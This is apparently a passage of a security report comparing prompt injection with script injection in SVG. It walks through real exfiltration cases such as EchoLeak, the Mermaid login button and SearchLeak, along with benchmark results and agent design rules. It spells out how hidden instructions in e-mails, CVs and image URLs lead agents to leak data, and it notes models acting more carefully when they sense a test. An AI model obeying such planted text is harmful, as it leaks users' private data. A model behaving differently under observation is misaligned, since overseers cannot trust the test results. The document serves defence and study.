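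| Let the viewer interact with links and animations | A sandboxed iframe with neither permission and a strict policy | Mislead the viewer or lead to a hostile page | Direct access to the content |
| Let the viewer interact with a stranger's program | A sandboxed iframe with scripts, no same-origin access, a strict policy and as few message functions as possible | Run code in the frame and misuse every function on the channel | Direct access to the content, and measurements it can trust |

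## Prompt injection and script injection: what they share and where they differ

An AI agent may read a stranger's SVG as text instead of displaying it. Restrictions on scripts then offer little protection, because the file can do harm without running any code if the model treats even one sentence in it as an instruction.

A language model's prompt is the text it receives before it writes its answer. An agent's prompt usually combines the developer's instructions, the user's request, and whatever the agent has fetched for the task, such as web pages or e-mails. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker puts instructions into the prompt to make the model do something its developer or user does not want.

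### Direct and indirect attacks

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the person using the system. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* gives the example of Kevin Liu, a Stanford student who got Microsoft's Bing Chat to reveal its earlier instructions by telling it to disregard them and then asking what they were.

In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in content that a model will read on someone else's behalf. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake et al., 2023) introduced this kind of attack and tested several versions of it. In one experiment, a short instruction hidden in the middle of a full Wikipedia article led the model, which was answering questions through a mock search engine, to a second set of instructions elsewhere. In another, the instructions were encoded to look like random characters, and the model decoded and followed them.

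Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the safety report published with those models, describes a more recent example. An attacker sends an e-mail containing hidden instructions to forward the last month of internal messages to an outside address. When the user asks an agent to summarise the inbox, the agent reads the hidden text and, if the attack succeeds, forwards the messages. The attacker can send the same e-mail to a thousand inboxes without choosing a particular victim.

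*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) describes EchoLeak, a similar flaw from 2025 in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work. Copilot processed an e-mail containing hidden text in the background and leaked confidential data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw.

Indirect prompt injection is the closer parallel to cross-site scripting because the attacker gets to use the victim's accounts and files. A direct attacker mostly gets what the system already offers its users, plus any secrets in its instructions.

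### Testing the analogy

The comparison with script injection rests on three premises:

1. Trusted instructions and untrusted data arrive through the same channel.
2. The program that interprets the channel may act on the data.
3. When it does, it uses authority that the author of the data does not have.

If all three conditions hold, a stranger who controls the data can use somebody else's authority. They hold for a web page that inserts a stranger's SVG without cleaning it and, in a slightly different way, for an agent that reads a stranger's e-mail.

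The premise about authority applies to prompt injection almost unchanged. A script in a bank's page can use the customer's session, and an injected instruction can use whatever accounts and tools the user has connected to the agent. In both cases the program is a confused deputy, like the compiler at Tymshare that overwrote the billing records. A model without tools can still give a misleading answer, but it can't send or delete anything. An injected instruction may also spread, as Scratch users suspected the costume script of doing. Cross reports that OpenAI's testers found instructions that, in simulated environments, made agents copy the instructions into e-mails, files and chat posts.

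Putting instructions and data in the same channel is a bigger problem for language models than for browsers. An SVG file can contain both shapes and scripts, but the browser parses them into different kinds of element before running anything, so it can turn the scripts off and still draw the shapes. A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's e-mail as one sequence of tokens (small pieces of text), with no separate place for text it must never obey.

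The premise that the program may act on the data needs the most qualification. Under the same conditions, a browser either always runs a given event handler or never does, regardless of the code's purpose. A model's response can vary between runs and with small changes in wording. The model may also recognise an instruction as an attack and ignore it, a defence no parser has. But it has a weakness that parsers lack, because a stranger can try to persuade it with a plausible story. *OpenAI Reveals How ChatGPT Now Fights Prompt Injection Attacks* (Lang, 2026) reports that OpenAI adopted this view in March 2026 and now compares prompt injection to social engineering, in which attackers manipulate human employees.

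### The NCSC's objection

ThreatDown's *Prompt injection could be the SQL injection of the future, warns NCSC* covered an early warning from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) about connecting language models to other services. Programs use SQL to query databases. In an SQL injection attack, someone types part of a database command into a website's form, and a carelessly written site passes it to the database as a command.

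In December 2025 the NCSC published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which argues against that comparison. When the term "prompt injection" appeared in 2022, people described it as a way of running commands. David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, argues that the underlying problem is more basic, and that security staff who rely on their experience with websites may choose defences that do not work.

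Developers eventually dealt with SQL injection by using parameterised queries, in which the program sends the database a command with blanks in it and supplies the user's text separately. The database parses the command before filling in the blanks, so the text cannot become part of the command. This works for any text, including text that nobody has anticipated. According to David C, cross-site scripting has a similar remedy, because browsers also process data and instructions differently.

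A language model, in contrast, only predicts the next token from the tokens so far. Developers can train it to prioritise their instructions, or mark untrusted text as data, but David C describes these measures as an attempt to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". Tymshare could fix its compiler, but he thinks a language model can't be fixed in a comparable way. He therefore advises organisations to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and not to use a model where they can't accept the remaining risk.

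Escaping shows the difference most clearly. If a website escapes a comment, every browser that follows the standard will display it as plain text. A developer can also put markers around an e-mail, tell the model that everything between them is data, and prevent strangers from typing the markers themselves. The markers make the model less likely to follow an instruction in the e-mail, but no rule forces it to treat the e-mail as data, and nobody can work out from a specification how much the markers help.

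There is also no fixed set of sentences that count as instructions, because the right response to the same words depends on what the user wants. Suppose an e-mail contains the request "Please send the report to Anna". If the user has asked for a summary, the agent should mention the request without acting on it. If the user has told the agent to deal with the day's routine requests, sending the report may be right. An SVG sanitiser does not face this difficulty, since a script element counts as a script in every file.

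For a filter on a model's input, developers therefore cannot fully check any of the four conditions for a safe sanitiser:

- Completeness would require a list of everything dangerous, but an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways. David C warns against filters that block known phrases for this reason.
- Agreement would require the filter to understand the text as the model does. A developer could use the same model as the filter, but then the filter would also read the stranger's instruction and might follow it.
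- Stability fails if the model translates, summarises or decodes the text later. The encoded instructions in the experiment by Greshake and colleagues became readable only inside the model's own work.
- Coverage is the easiest to check, because developers can list a program's inputs. But an agent with a browser chooses new pages as it works, and text also reaches it through file names, error messages and pictures.

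David C's contrast is sharper for SQL than for SVG. A parameterised query works because a customer's name never has to act as a command. A drawing in an editor has to remain live markup, which is why Scratch's filter needed so many repairs. An agent is more like the drawing editor, because users want it to understand an e-mail and often to act on it. Even so, people who repair SVG filters can work from a written standard and the browser's own code, which Chrome's developers reused to close a gap in their sanitiser. Developers of language models have no equivalent code to consult.

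### A drawing with no script in it

This is the gold disc from the start of the report with one line added:

```
<svg width="120" height="80">
  <desc>A gold disc on a dark blue background</desc>
  <rect width="120" height="80" fill="navy" />
  <circle cx="60" cy="40" r="25" fill="gold" />
</svg>
```

The new line is a description. Browsers do not display it, but screen readers can use it to tell blind people what the picture shows. If someone replaced the description with a sentence addressed to an AI agent, the picture would look the same. The file would still contain no script, event handler, link or style rule, so a sanitiser that removes active content would leave it unchanged. An image tag would display it safely, and there would be no request for a Content Security Policy to block.

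SVG files can also contain text that people do not see, such as comments, or words painted in the background colour or outside the visible area. Text can be hidden in other file formats too. David C gives the example of a job applicant whose CV looks ordinary to the employer's staff but contains a hidden instruction for the employer's model to approve it for interview.

The effect resembles a parser differential, except that it arises between a person and a model, which take in different parts of the same file. If the person sees only the picture and the model receives the source text, a human check before the agent starts is weak protection.

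Developers can reduce the gap by converting the drawing to a PNG and giving the model only the pixels. This removes descriptions, comments and anything outside the visible area. It also removes every script, but it is only a partial defence against prompt injection because any words in the picture remain, including those too faint or small for a person to notice. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues used an injection through a picture to make LLaVA, a model that accepts images as well as text, misidentify what the picture showed.

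A filter could delete all the text from a drawing, both visible and hidden, but that would make a map or a circuit diagram useless to the model. If the cleaned file also went to people, blind readers would lose the descriptions they rely on. To avoid these problems, the filter would have to remove only the instructions, and it has no rule for telling them apart from information.

### What detectors and training achieve

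Developers mainly combine three kinds of defence. They train the model to follow its developer and user rather than the content it reads. They mark untrusted content, as in Microsoft's spotlighting technique. They also run detectors, usually smaller models that look for signs of an attack in the text or in the main model's internal activity.

Detection involves the same conflict between safety and accuracy as sanitising. Suppose an agent reads 10,000 harmless e-mails for every hostile one, and its detector catches 99% of hostile e-mails but also flags 1% of harmless ones. The detector will raise about 100 false alarms for each attack it catches. If every alarm interrupts the user, the user may soon begin to dismiss them. If the detector silently blocks what it flags, the agent will miss those 100 or so harmless e-mails.

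Testers measure these defences by placing an instruction in content that the agent will encounter during a task and counting how often the agent obeys it. Anthropic tests four settings: programming, tool use, controlling a computer through its screen, and web browsing. The security firm Gray Swan runs a benchmark that covers several companies' models. The table lists 2026 results reported by VentureBeat and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Most of them come from Anthropic's system cards.

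| Model | Test | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | Programming, up to 200 attempts | 0% without safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Controlling a screen, up to 200 attempts | 78.6% without safeguards, 57.1% with them |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (May) | Browsing, one attempt | 31.5% without safeguards, 0.5% with them |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan benchmark, up to 15 attempts | 5.5% |
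| Claude Opus 5 (July) | Browsing, 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark, up to 15 attempts | 2.0% |

The setting mattered more than the model in some of these tests. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a restricted programming environment but failed to resist in most of the screen-control tests. A company that looked only at the programming result would have badly underestimated the risk of attacks on an agent that controls a screen.

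For Claude Opus 4.8 in a browser, most of the protection came from the safeguards around the model, which cut successful attacks by a factor of about 60. Training had also made the models themselves more resistant. VentureBeat reports that without safeguards, the attack success rate in this test was 50.7% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 5.9% for Mythos Preview, a model customers could not yet buy.

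Later Anthropic models have at least kept these gains. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 was its most robust model so far on the outside benchmark. In these tests, a classifier could block a request and pass it to Claude Opus 4.8 to answer, so the results describe the product customers use, not one model alone. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test. Opus 5.5 also refused malicious requests from its own users less often than the other models in the comparison, so resistance to injected instructions does not imply caution about users' instructions.

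OpenAI's results are harder to compare because the company reports the share of attacks a model resists and has tested different things for different models. In April 2026, it tested GPT-5.5 only against known attacks on connectors, the links between the model and outside services. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the next model as having low failure rates against direct attacks and higher ones against attacks through tools and outside content. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra calls that model significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol.

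The gap between direct and indirect attacks remained in October. Cross reports that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones, taking the second figure from a blog's analysis of OpenAI's system card. At those rates, one direct attack in 10,000 succeeded, compared with about one indirect attack in 35. The smaller GPT-6 Luna resisted 95.80% of indirect attacks, so about one in 24 succeeded.

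### How much a score of zero proves

Claude Opus 5's result in a browser, no failures in 129 scenarios, is the best evidence so far against the NCSC's pessimism. The Decoder's headline suggests that the model may have solved the problem there, but the true failure rate could still be above zero. If that rate were r, the chance of seeing no failures in 129 independent scenarios would be (1 − r)^129, which is still 5% when r is 2.3%. So even if the scenarios were a fair sample of what the agent will meet, the test could not confidently rule out rates below about 2%.

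The attacks used to test a defence may not be a fair sample of the attacks it will face, because attackers choose their methods after seeing the defence. Defences that do well against a fixed set of attacks generally do worse against attackers who adapt to them.

A model may also behave more carefully when it recognises that it is being tested. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on OpenAI's November 2026 system card, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI warns in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". The warning is in the alignment section, which covers the model's own conduct, but it also applies to tests of prompt injection.

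Models can also become less resistant to attack. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI found that its GPT-6.2 models had become less resistant to jailbreaks, which are users' attempts to get a model to break its developer's rules, and only partly made up the loss. Jailbreaks differ from indirect injection, but resistance to both depends on training. A browser maker that fixes a parsing flaw can add a test to catch the flaw if it returns. A model developer can also retest a new model on old attacks, but passing those tests is weak evidence that the model will resist the same attacks when they are reworded.

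### One per cent, 200 times

Attackers rarely have to stop after one attempt. Let p be the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If n attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that 200 attempts all fail is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, so the attacker has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. To keep that chance below 1%, the defence would have to stop all but about one attempt in 20,000.

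The 1% figure is realistic. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that rate from an Anthropic test in which an adaptive attacker combined several known techniques. It describes the rate as a meaningful risk and the problem as unsolved.

Independence is a less realistic assumption. The next table compares the formula with measured results for Claude Opus 4.6 and the older Claude Opus 4.5. The Opus 4.6 results come from the screen-control test without safeguards, and the Opus 4.5 results come from a Gray Swan benchmark described in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

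| Model and number of attempts | Success on one attempt | At least one success, if attempts were independent | At least one success, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, 10 attempts | 4.7% | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 100 attempts | 4.7% | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 200 attempts | 17.8% | Almost 100% | 78.6% |

The formula's estimate is close for ten attempts but much too high for 100 or 200, probably because some scenarios are far harder to attack than others. For example, if each of 100 scenarios has a 1% success rate, an attacker who makes 200 attempts at each will succeed in about 87 of them. If the attack always works in one scenario and never works in the other 99, the average success rate for a single attempt is still 1%, but the attacker will succeed in only one scenario, however many attempts they make.

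More generally, (1 − p)ⁿ is a convex function of p, so its average over scenarios with different success rates is at least as large as its value at the average rate. When the rates differ, all n attempts are therefore more likely to fail than the formula predicts, as long as the attempts within each scenario are independent. An attacker who learns from each failure breaks that assumption and may succeed more often than the formula predicts.

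A reported rate of 1% can thus mean very different risks in different tests, so a useful report includes the success rate for one attempt, the rate after many attempts, and the share of scenarios in which any attempt succeeded. The measured rates in the table are lower than those calculated with the formula, but 63% and 78.6% are still far too high for an agent with access to private files.

### Why lower rates still matter

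Developers reply that each layer of defence reduces the harm even if none is perfect. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes Anthropic's Boris Cherny, who puts the success rate of prompt injection against Claude Opus 5 at "~0" in the programming tool Claude Code. That figure reflects the combined effect of the model's training, detectors that monitor its internal activity, and a further safeguard in the tool. If two layers fail independently, their failure rates multiply, so two layers that each miss one attack in 50 together miss one in 2,500. But an attack that gets past the model may also be more likely to get past a detector built in a similar way, which would reduce the benefit.

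How much a lower success rate helps depends on the attacker. If an attacker sends one hostile e-mail to each of 1,000 agents, cutting the rate from 1% to 0.1% reduces the expected number of victims tenfold, from ten to one. If a persistent attacker makes 200 independent attempts against one person, the same cut reduces the chance of at least one success about fivefold, from 87% to 18%.

Failed attempts also give defenders a chance to respond. David C expects attackers to need several attempts to refine an attack, and advises organisations to log what their agents do and to investigate failed tool calls. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, a defender who detects and stops the attack after 20 attempts instead of 200 reduces the chance that at least one succeeds from 87% to 18%. Making the model ten times more resistant would achieve the same reduction. But monitoring cannot reveal attempts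 that an attacker makes in private, and anyone can practise on their own copy of a product that is on general sale.

Neither side expects the rate of successful attacks to reach zero and stay there. The Decoder notes that OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, which is close to the NCSC's position. The two sides differ more over which tasks can tolerate the attacks that still succeed. An agent that sorts newsletters can fail once in several thousand attacks without much harm. The same rate may be unacceptable for an agent that pays invoices, unless its developers also restrict what it can do with its tools after it reads untrusted text.

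## When an assistant's answer is itself untrusted markup

An assistant with no tool for sending messages can still leak private data, because a browser displays its answers. Most models write in Markdown, a simple notation for bold text, links and pictures. The chat program converts the Markdown to HTML and puts it into its own page. If a stranger's instruction has shaped the answer, the program is putting a stranger's markup into a page that holds the user's session, much as Scratch did with costumes.

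An attack of this kind has four steps:

1. The model reads a stranger's text, for example in an e-mail, a shared document or a web page.
2. The text changes the answer, so that the model writes a link, picture or drawing that the stranger wanted.
3. The chat program renders the answer, which means that it turns the text into elements of a page.
4. The browser acts on those elements by running a script, fetching a file or offering a link to click.

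The first two steps are prompt injection, and the last two are the older problem of untrusted markup. Web developers learned long ago to distrust what visitors type into a form, but an assistant's answer is easier to trust by mistake because the company's own model wrote it.

### Answers that become part of the page

In early 2025, ChatGPT displayed SVG code in a chat as live graphics when someone reopened the chat or followed a public link to it. The page should have shown the code as text. The attacker could be the person who had the conversation, and the victim could be anyone who opened the link.

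MITRE's official record, *CVE-2025-43714* (2025), classifies the flaw as HTML injection, meaning that a stranger could add elements to the page. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, scored it 6.5 out of 10, with a low impact on confidentiality and integrity. Cyber Security News called it stored cross-site scripting, in which a site saves an attacker's script and delivers it to later visitors. That is possible in principle because event handlers in an inserted SVG can run, but a Content Security Policy can block them, and MITRE's record does not mention any script running. The researcher who found the flaw, known as zer0dac, presented it as a way to deceive people. A false warning or a link to a fake login page is more convincing at ChatGPT's own address than on an unknown site.

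MITRE lists ChatGPT as affected up to 30 March 2025. Fast Feed's *CHATGPT*, a summary of zer0dac's article, reports that a patch followed, but it is a weak source because it credits the discovery to a security company rather than to zer0dac.

Other programs did let an answer run scripts. OpenCode, an open-source agent that writes software, inserted any HTML in the model's answer into its web interface and had neither DOMPurify nor a Content Security Policy to stop scripts. According to vuln.today's *CVE-2026-22813* (2026), anyone who controlled the answer could run code with the origin of OpenCode's page, which a server on the developer's computer provides. The maintainers fixed this in version 1.1.10. AnythingLLM, a program for asking questions about documents, had a smaller gap before version 1.12.1. Vulners' *CVE-2026-41318* traces it to a rule that unsafely copied a picture's text description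 into the page's HTML.

DeepChat, another open-source agent platform, did filter the SVG drawings that its models produce. The filter searched the source text for the prefix that marks a link as code. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-43900* (2026), an answer could evade the filter by writing the prefix in encoded characters, which the browser decoded when the drawing entered the page. The code ran once the victim interacted with the drawing. The flaw has a severity score of 9.3 in the advisory, and version 1.0.4-beta.1 fixes it.

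The same kind of mismatch defeated the early checks in Mozilla's Springfield. An attacker there needed an account with permission to upload images, but in an agent platform the model writes the file, so a stranger may only need to get the model to read some text.

### How a picture leaks data without a script

Suppose a chat program removes every script from its answers. It can still leak data if it displays pictures from outside servers.

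In an ordinary HTTP leak, the sender writes the picture's address in advance, so the request reveals little more than the viewer's network address. A model can write the address after it has read private data. If it follows a hidden instruction to put the user's latest security code into the address of a picture on an attacker's server, the browser sends the code to that server when it requests the picture, whether or not the server returns one.

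A filter that looks for scripts would not delete such a picture. The image tag's protections don't help either, because they restrict what a file can do after it arrives, and by then the data has already left in the request for the file.

*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Willison, 2025) describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Willison had already seen related attacks in a dozen products. In the usual version, the model puts private data into a link, and the data leaves when the user clicks it. EchoLeak needed no click because browsers fetch images automatically. Copilot's Content Security Policy should have blocked the image request, but it allowed a domain that forwarded requests elsewhere.

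The security firm Aim Labs reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May, according to Information Security Buzz, so customers had nothing to install. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) lists the flaw's severity as 9.3 and reports no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

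### A login button inside a diagram

Later that year, the researcher Adam Logue found another way to get data out of Copilot, using Mermaid, a text notation for flow charts and similar diagrams that software draws as SVG. An assistant that can write Mermaid can therefore produce a drawing with links and styles, even if it never writes SVG.

daily.dev's summary of Logue's article describes the attack. Logue hid instructions in an Excel document. When Copilot processed the document, it fetched the user's recent e-mails, converted them to hexadecimal digits and put the digits into a link. The link sat behind a fake login button, which Copilot drew as part of a Mermaid diagram with the help of custom styling. If the user clicked the button, the browser sent the e-mails to Logue's server. Hexadecimal uses two characters for each byte, so an e-mail of 500 plain letters would add 1,000 characters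 to the address, but the user saw only the button.

Microsoft responded by removing interactive content from the diagrams. This is a more durable fix than searching for suspicious links, because a diagram without working links cannot send data through one, however an attacker encodes it. Users can no longer click on parts of a diagram, but probably few of them need to. Displaying an SVG file through the image tag involves the same trade-off. Logue received no reward because Copilot was outside Microsoft's bounty programme at the time. Logue had published the details by 23 October 2025, when Red Hot Cyber's *A serious bug in Microsoft 365 Copilot leads to data exfiltration* (2025) appeared.

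### A filter that ran too late

In June 2026 the security firm Varonis published a third flaw in Copilot, this one in its business search service. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes three weaknesses that worked only in combination.

The attack began with a link to Microsoft's own website. The link contained a search query that Copilot treated as an instruction, so a user who clicked it started a search of their own mailbox without typing anything. Copilot then wrote an answer containing a picture whose address included an e-mail's title, which can include a login code.

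As a safeguard against HTML in answers, Microsoft's Copilot wrapped the finished answer in an element that makes the browser show markup as plain text. But Copilot also displayed the answer piece by piece while the model was still writing, so the browser requested the picture before the wrapping was applied. The safeguard worked on the finished text but failed the coverage condition because it didn't protect the unfinished text.

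The remaining obstacle was the Content Security Policy, which allowed pictures from Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Bing has a feature that looks up a picture from its address, and Bing's server fetches the picture to do this. The browser sent its request to Bing, as the policy permitted, and Bing passed the data on to the attacker's server. A browser's policy has no effect on requests that a server makes afterwards.

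Microsoft has fixed the flaw, CVE-2026-42824. It rated the flaw critical, although The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) notes that Microsoft scored it only 6.5 and the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5. The ChatGPT flaw also scored 6.5, but it mainly let strangers display misleading content, while SearchLeak exposed e-mails, meeting details and company files. The scores are therefore a poor guide to what each flaw put at risk.

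EchoLeak and SearchLeak both defeated the policy by using a permitted domain that would contact an address the attacker chose. Varonis advises security teams to look for such domains in their policies.

The firm's other main recommendation is to clean an answer at the moment of display. This is harder than cleaning a finished file because part of a tag may arrive before the rest. A program can handle this by building only permitted elements as the text comes in, and by holding back each picture until it has received and checked the whole address. The simplest rule is to show no pictures from outside addresses, as TurboWarp does with costumes, though this would make an assistant that helps people shop or travel much less useful.

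Fetching external images through a developer's own server hides the user's IP address, but if the server requests any URL the model writes, it delivers the data just as Bing did.

### Programs and panels in the conversation

Assistants now also display whole programs. A user may ask for a mortgage calculator and receive a working one that the model wrote in HTML and JavaScript. A connected service may also supply a panel, such as a dashboard of sales figures that the user can filter by region. Both need scripts, so assistants run them in sandboxed frames instead of cleaning them.

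The frame's settings are easy to get wrong. Open WebUI, a self-hosted platform, could attach extra content to an answer and load it in a frame. According to vuln.today's *CVE-2026-26193* (2026), versions before 0.6.44 let this frame run scripts and gave it same-origin access, even when the same-origin setting was off. A user could therefore edit a saved chat to plant a script that ran when someone else opened it. As with TurboWarp's frame, either permission alone would have been much safer.

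MCP Apps is the main standard for panels from connected services. It extends the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI agents to tools and data. The extension's authors include staff of Anthropic and OpenAI and the two creators of MCP-UI, an earlier system for panels. Model Context Protocol (2026) announced the finished extension on 26 January 2026. Claude, the agent Goose and a test version of VS Code supported it, and ChatGPT was to follow that week. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) explains that the July release of MCP moved the extension into a separately versioned framework, so that it can change without changes to the core protocol.

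*SEP-1865* (Salomon, Yosef and colleagues, 2025) specifies how a server, which offers tools, can display a panel in the host, which is the chat program. The specification's stable version dates from the launch. The server's developer declares the panel's HTML in advance. When the model calls the panel's tool, the host loads this HTML in a sandboxed frame and sends it the tool's input and result.

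A host that is a web page must put the panel in a frame inside another frame. The outer frame has scripts and same-origin access, but it must come from a different origin than the host, so its scripts cannot reach the conversation. By default, the panel can run its own scripts and show pictures stored inside it, but it cannot connect to any outside server. If the panel needs outside data, its developer lists the domains, and the host must block all others.

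The host can inspect an MCP panel's HTML when it connects to the server, before any hostile data arrives. A generated program, such as a calculator, does not exist until the model writes it, possibly just after reading a stranger's web page, so its frame has to be safe for any program.

### What a panel may ask its host to do

A panel that could only draw on the screen would be little more useful than a picture, so Salomon and colleagues let it send requests to the host in a format the host can log. The table lists the requests with the largest consequences.

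| Request | Result | The host's checks |
|---|---|---|
| Call a tool | The host runs a tool on the panel's own server and returns the result | Must refuse tools that the developer has closed to panels; may ask the user |
| Post a message | The text joins the conversation in the user's role, and the model responds | May ask the user |
| Update the model's context | The model receives the text in later turns | May show the text to the user |
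| Open a link | The address opens in the user's browser | May refuse |

When a user clicks "Refresh" on a dashboard, the panel sends the host a request to call the server's refresh tool. The host checks that the developer has made this tool available to panels, may prompt the user for approval, passes the call to the server and returns the new figures to the panel. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Apps Overview* recommends reserving such tools for panels and hiding them from the model, so that they don't clutter its context.

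All the checks that involve the user are optional, so a host complies with the specification whether it asks the user before every tool call or never asks.

### Is the channel narrow enough?

The designers' argument depends on the host standing between the panel and everything else. A panel cannot read the host's page or cookies, and every request it makes passes through code that the host's developers control. It can call tools only on its own server, so a weather panel cannot directly use the tool that reads the user's e-mail. Salomon and colleagues also limited the first version to plain HTML, because the ordinary browser sandbox already handles it. They postponed panels that load an existing website, partly because a host could not review them in advance.

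These protections are better than those of the programs that inserted answers straight into the page. A script in a well-built panel cannot do what a script in a costume could do on the Scratch website.

The advance review has two weaknesses. Salomon and colleagues suggest that hosts look for "obvious malicious patterns" in the HTML, but such a denylist misses attacks that aren't on it. They also suggest storing a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the HTML changes. But the HTML may load scripts from domains the developer has declared, and those scripts can change without changing the hash.

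The Content Security Policy has a similar limit. The server's developer writes the list of permitted domains, so a dishonest developer can include their own unless the host applies a stricter list. Such a developer hardly needs to, because the panel can send whatever the user types to its server in a tool call, which the host carries and the frame's policy does not cover. The policy is more useful against an outsider who gets a script into an honest developer's panel, but that script can still make every request in the table. It could ask the host to open a link with data in the address, as in the Mermaid attack, so a careful host would show the user the full address first.

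The most serious objection is that a panel may be able to bypass the host's rules by sending messages to the model. The weather panel cannot call the e-mail tool, but it can post a message requesting the call, and the model may have access to that tool. If the model makes the call, it acts as a confused deputy, and the host carries out a request that its own rules forbid the panel to make directly.

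Model Context Protocol presents the same ability as an advantage of panels. An app can request an outcome, such as scheduling a meeting, and the host arranges it through services the user has already connected, so developers don't each have to write a separate connection to every calendar and e-mail provider. The same function creates both the convenience and the danger, so a host cannot remove the danger by fixing a bug.

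The problem is worse because panel messages carry the user's role. Salomon and colleagues' format allows no other role, and they recommend that the host preserve it. A model may therefore give a stranger's text sent this way the trust it was trained to reserve for the user. A context update is less direct because it waits for a later turn, but Model Context Protocol's announcement describes such updates as something a panel can do "quietly".

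Hosts are free to ask for consent at each of these points, but the answer is reliable only if the request appears outside the frame. The panel's own scripts report what happens inside the frame, and a hostile panel can report a click that nobody made. The host also has to show the exact text that it will give to the model. To avoid wearing users down, a host could ask only when a message might lead to a consequential action and let a chart refresh without asking.

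A host could also label a panel's message as coming from the panel and treat it like any other untrusted content. The model could still act on "the user selected option B" but would have less reason to obey a request to search the mailbox. This departs from the recommendation about roles but doesn't violate any strict requirement.

A panel can now also ask the host's model to write text for it directly, according to code from the official MCP Apps software kit displayed by the security company Socket. Comments in the code again recommend, but do not require, that hosts limit how often panels do this and get the user's approval. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Apps Working Group Charter*, first published in May 2026, lists the work of formalising the security model and extending the sandbox and permissions as "In Progress". The charter also includes plans to test whether each host applies the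 documented restrictions.

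## Limiting what an agent can do after it reads untrusted content

A developer who puts a stranger's drawing in a sandboxed iframe does not have to judge whether the drawing is hostile, because the browser restricts it either way. Developers of AI agents can similarly assume that any text may mislead the model and decide in advance what a misled model can do. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must have no way to trigger a harmful action. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can reliably meet this requirement, because such agents need powerful tools for whatever task comes up. An agent built for one job is more likely to meet it, since its developers know which actions the job requires.

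### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three abilities that together let an attacker steal data:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to communicate with the outside.

To steal data through an agent, an attacker needs untrusted content that carries the instruction, private data to take, and a route for receiving it. The theft fails if any of the three is missing. The leaks from Copilot showed that a link or an image's URL can serve as the route, so the agent doesn't need an e-mail tool.

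Willison wrote the warning mainly for people who combine tools from different suppliers, for example through MCP. A supplier can fix a leak in its own product but cannot control which other tools a user adds. A single tool can also supply all three abilities. GitHub's official MCP server could read public bug reports, which anyone can write. It could also read private code and publicly propose code changes.

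Meta published a related rule four months later, partly inspired by Willison's trifecta and partly by a policy for the Chromium browser. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) allows an agent no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it changes something or communicates externally.

A new session starts with an empty context, so earlier text can no longer influence the model. If a task needs all three properties in one session, a person must approve the agent's actions, or they must pass another reliable check.

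The trifecta describes theft, while Meta's rule also covers damage. Suppose an agent reads incoming e-mail and can delete files on a company's server, but cannot send anything out. An attacker could not use it to steal the files, because it lacks one part of the trifecta. But an injected instruction could make it delete them. Meta's rule covers this case because the agent has all three properties in the rule.

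Meta gives an example of each permitted pair. A travel assistant that reads the web and holds private details has to ask the user before it books or pays, and it may open only web addresses that came from trusted sources, not ones it composed. A research assistant can contact any website, but its browser has none of the user's logins. A programming agent that changes a company's live systems reads only material by authors the company trusts.

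An agent can also switch to a different pair of capabilities during a session. It might browse freely and then gain access to internal systems, provided it loses the ability to communicate. That loss has to be permanent because any instructions the agent picked up on the web are still in its context.

Neither rule covers every harm. An agent with no private data can still post spam or give its user false information, and Meta says its rule is no substitute for least privilege. Both rules also treat the agent as a single unit, but many tasks need all three abilities. Developers can often divide such a task so that any model reading untrusted text cannot choose what the tools do.

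### Fixing the plan before reading

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six ways to restrict an agent.

| Design | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | A hostile request can select an unsuitable action from the list |
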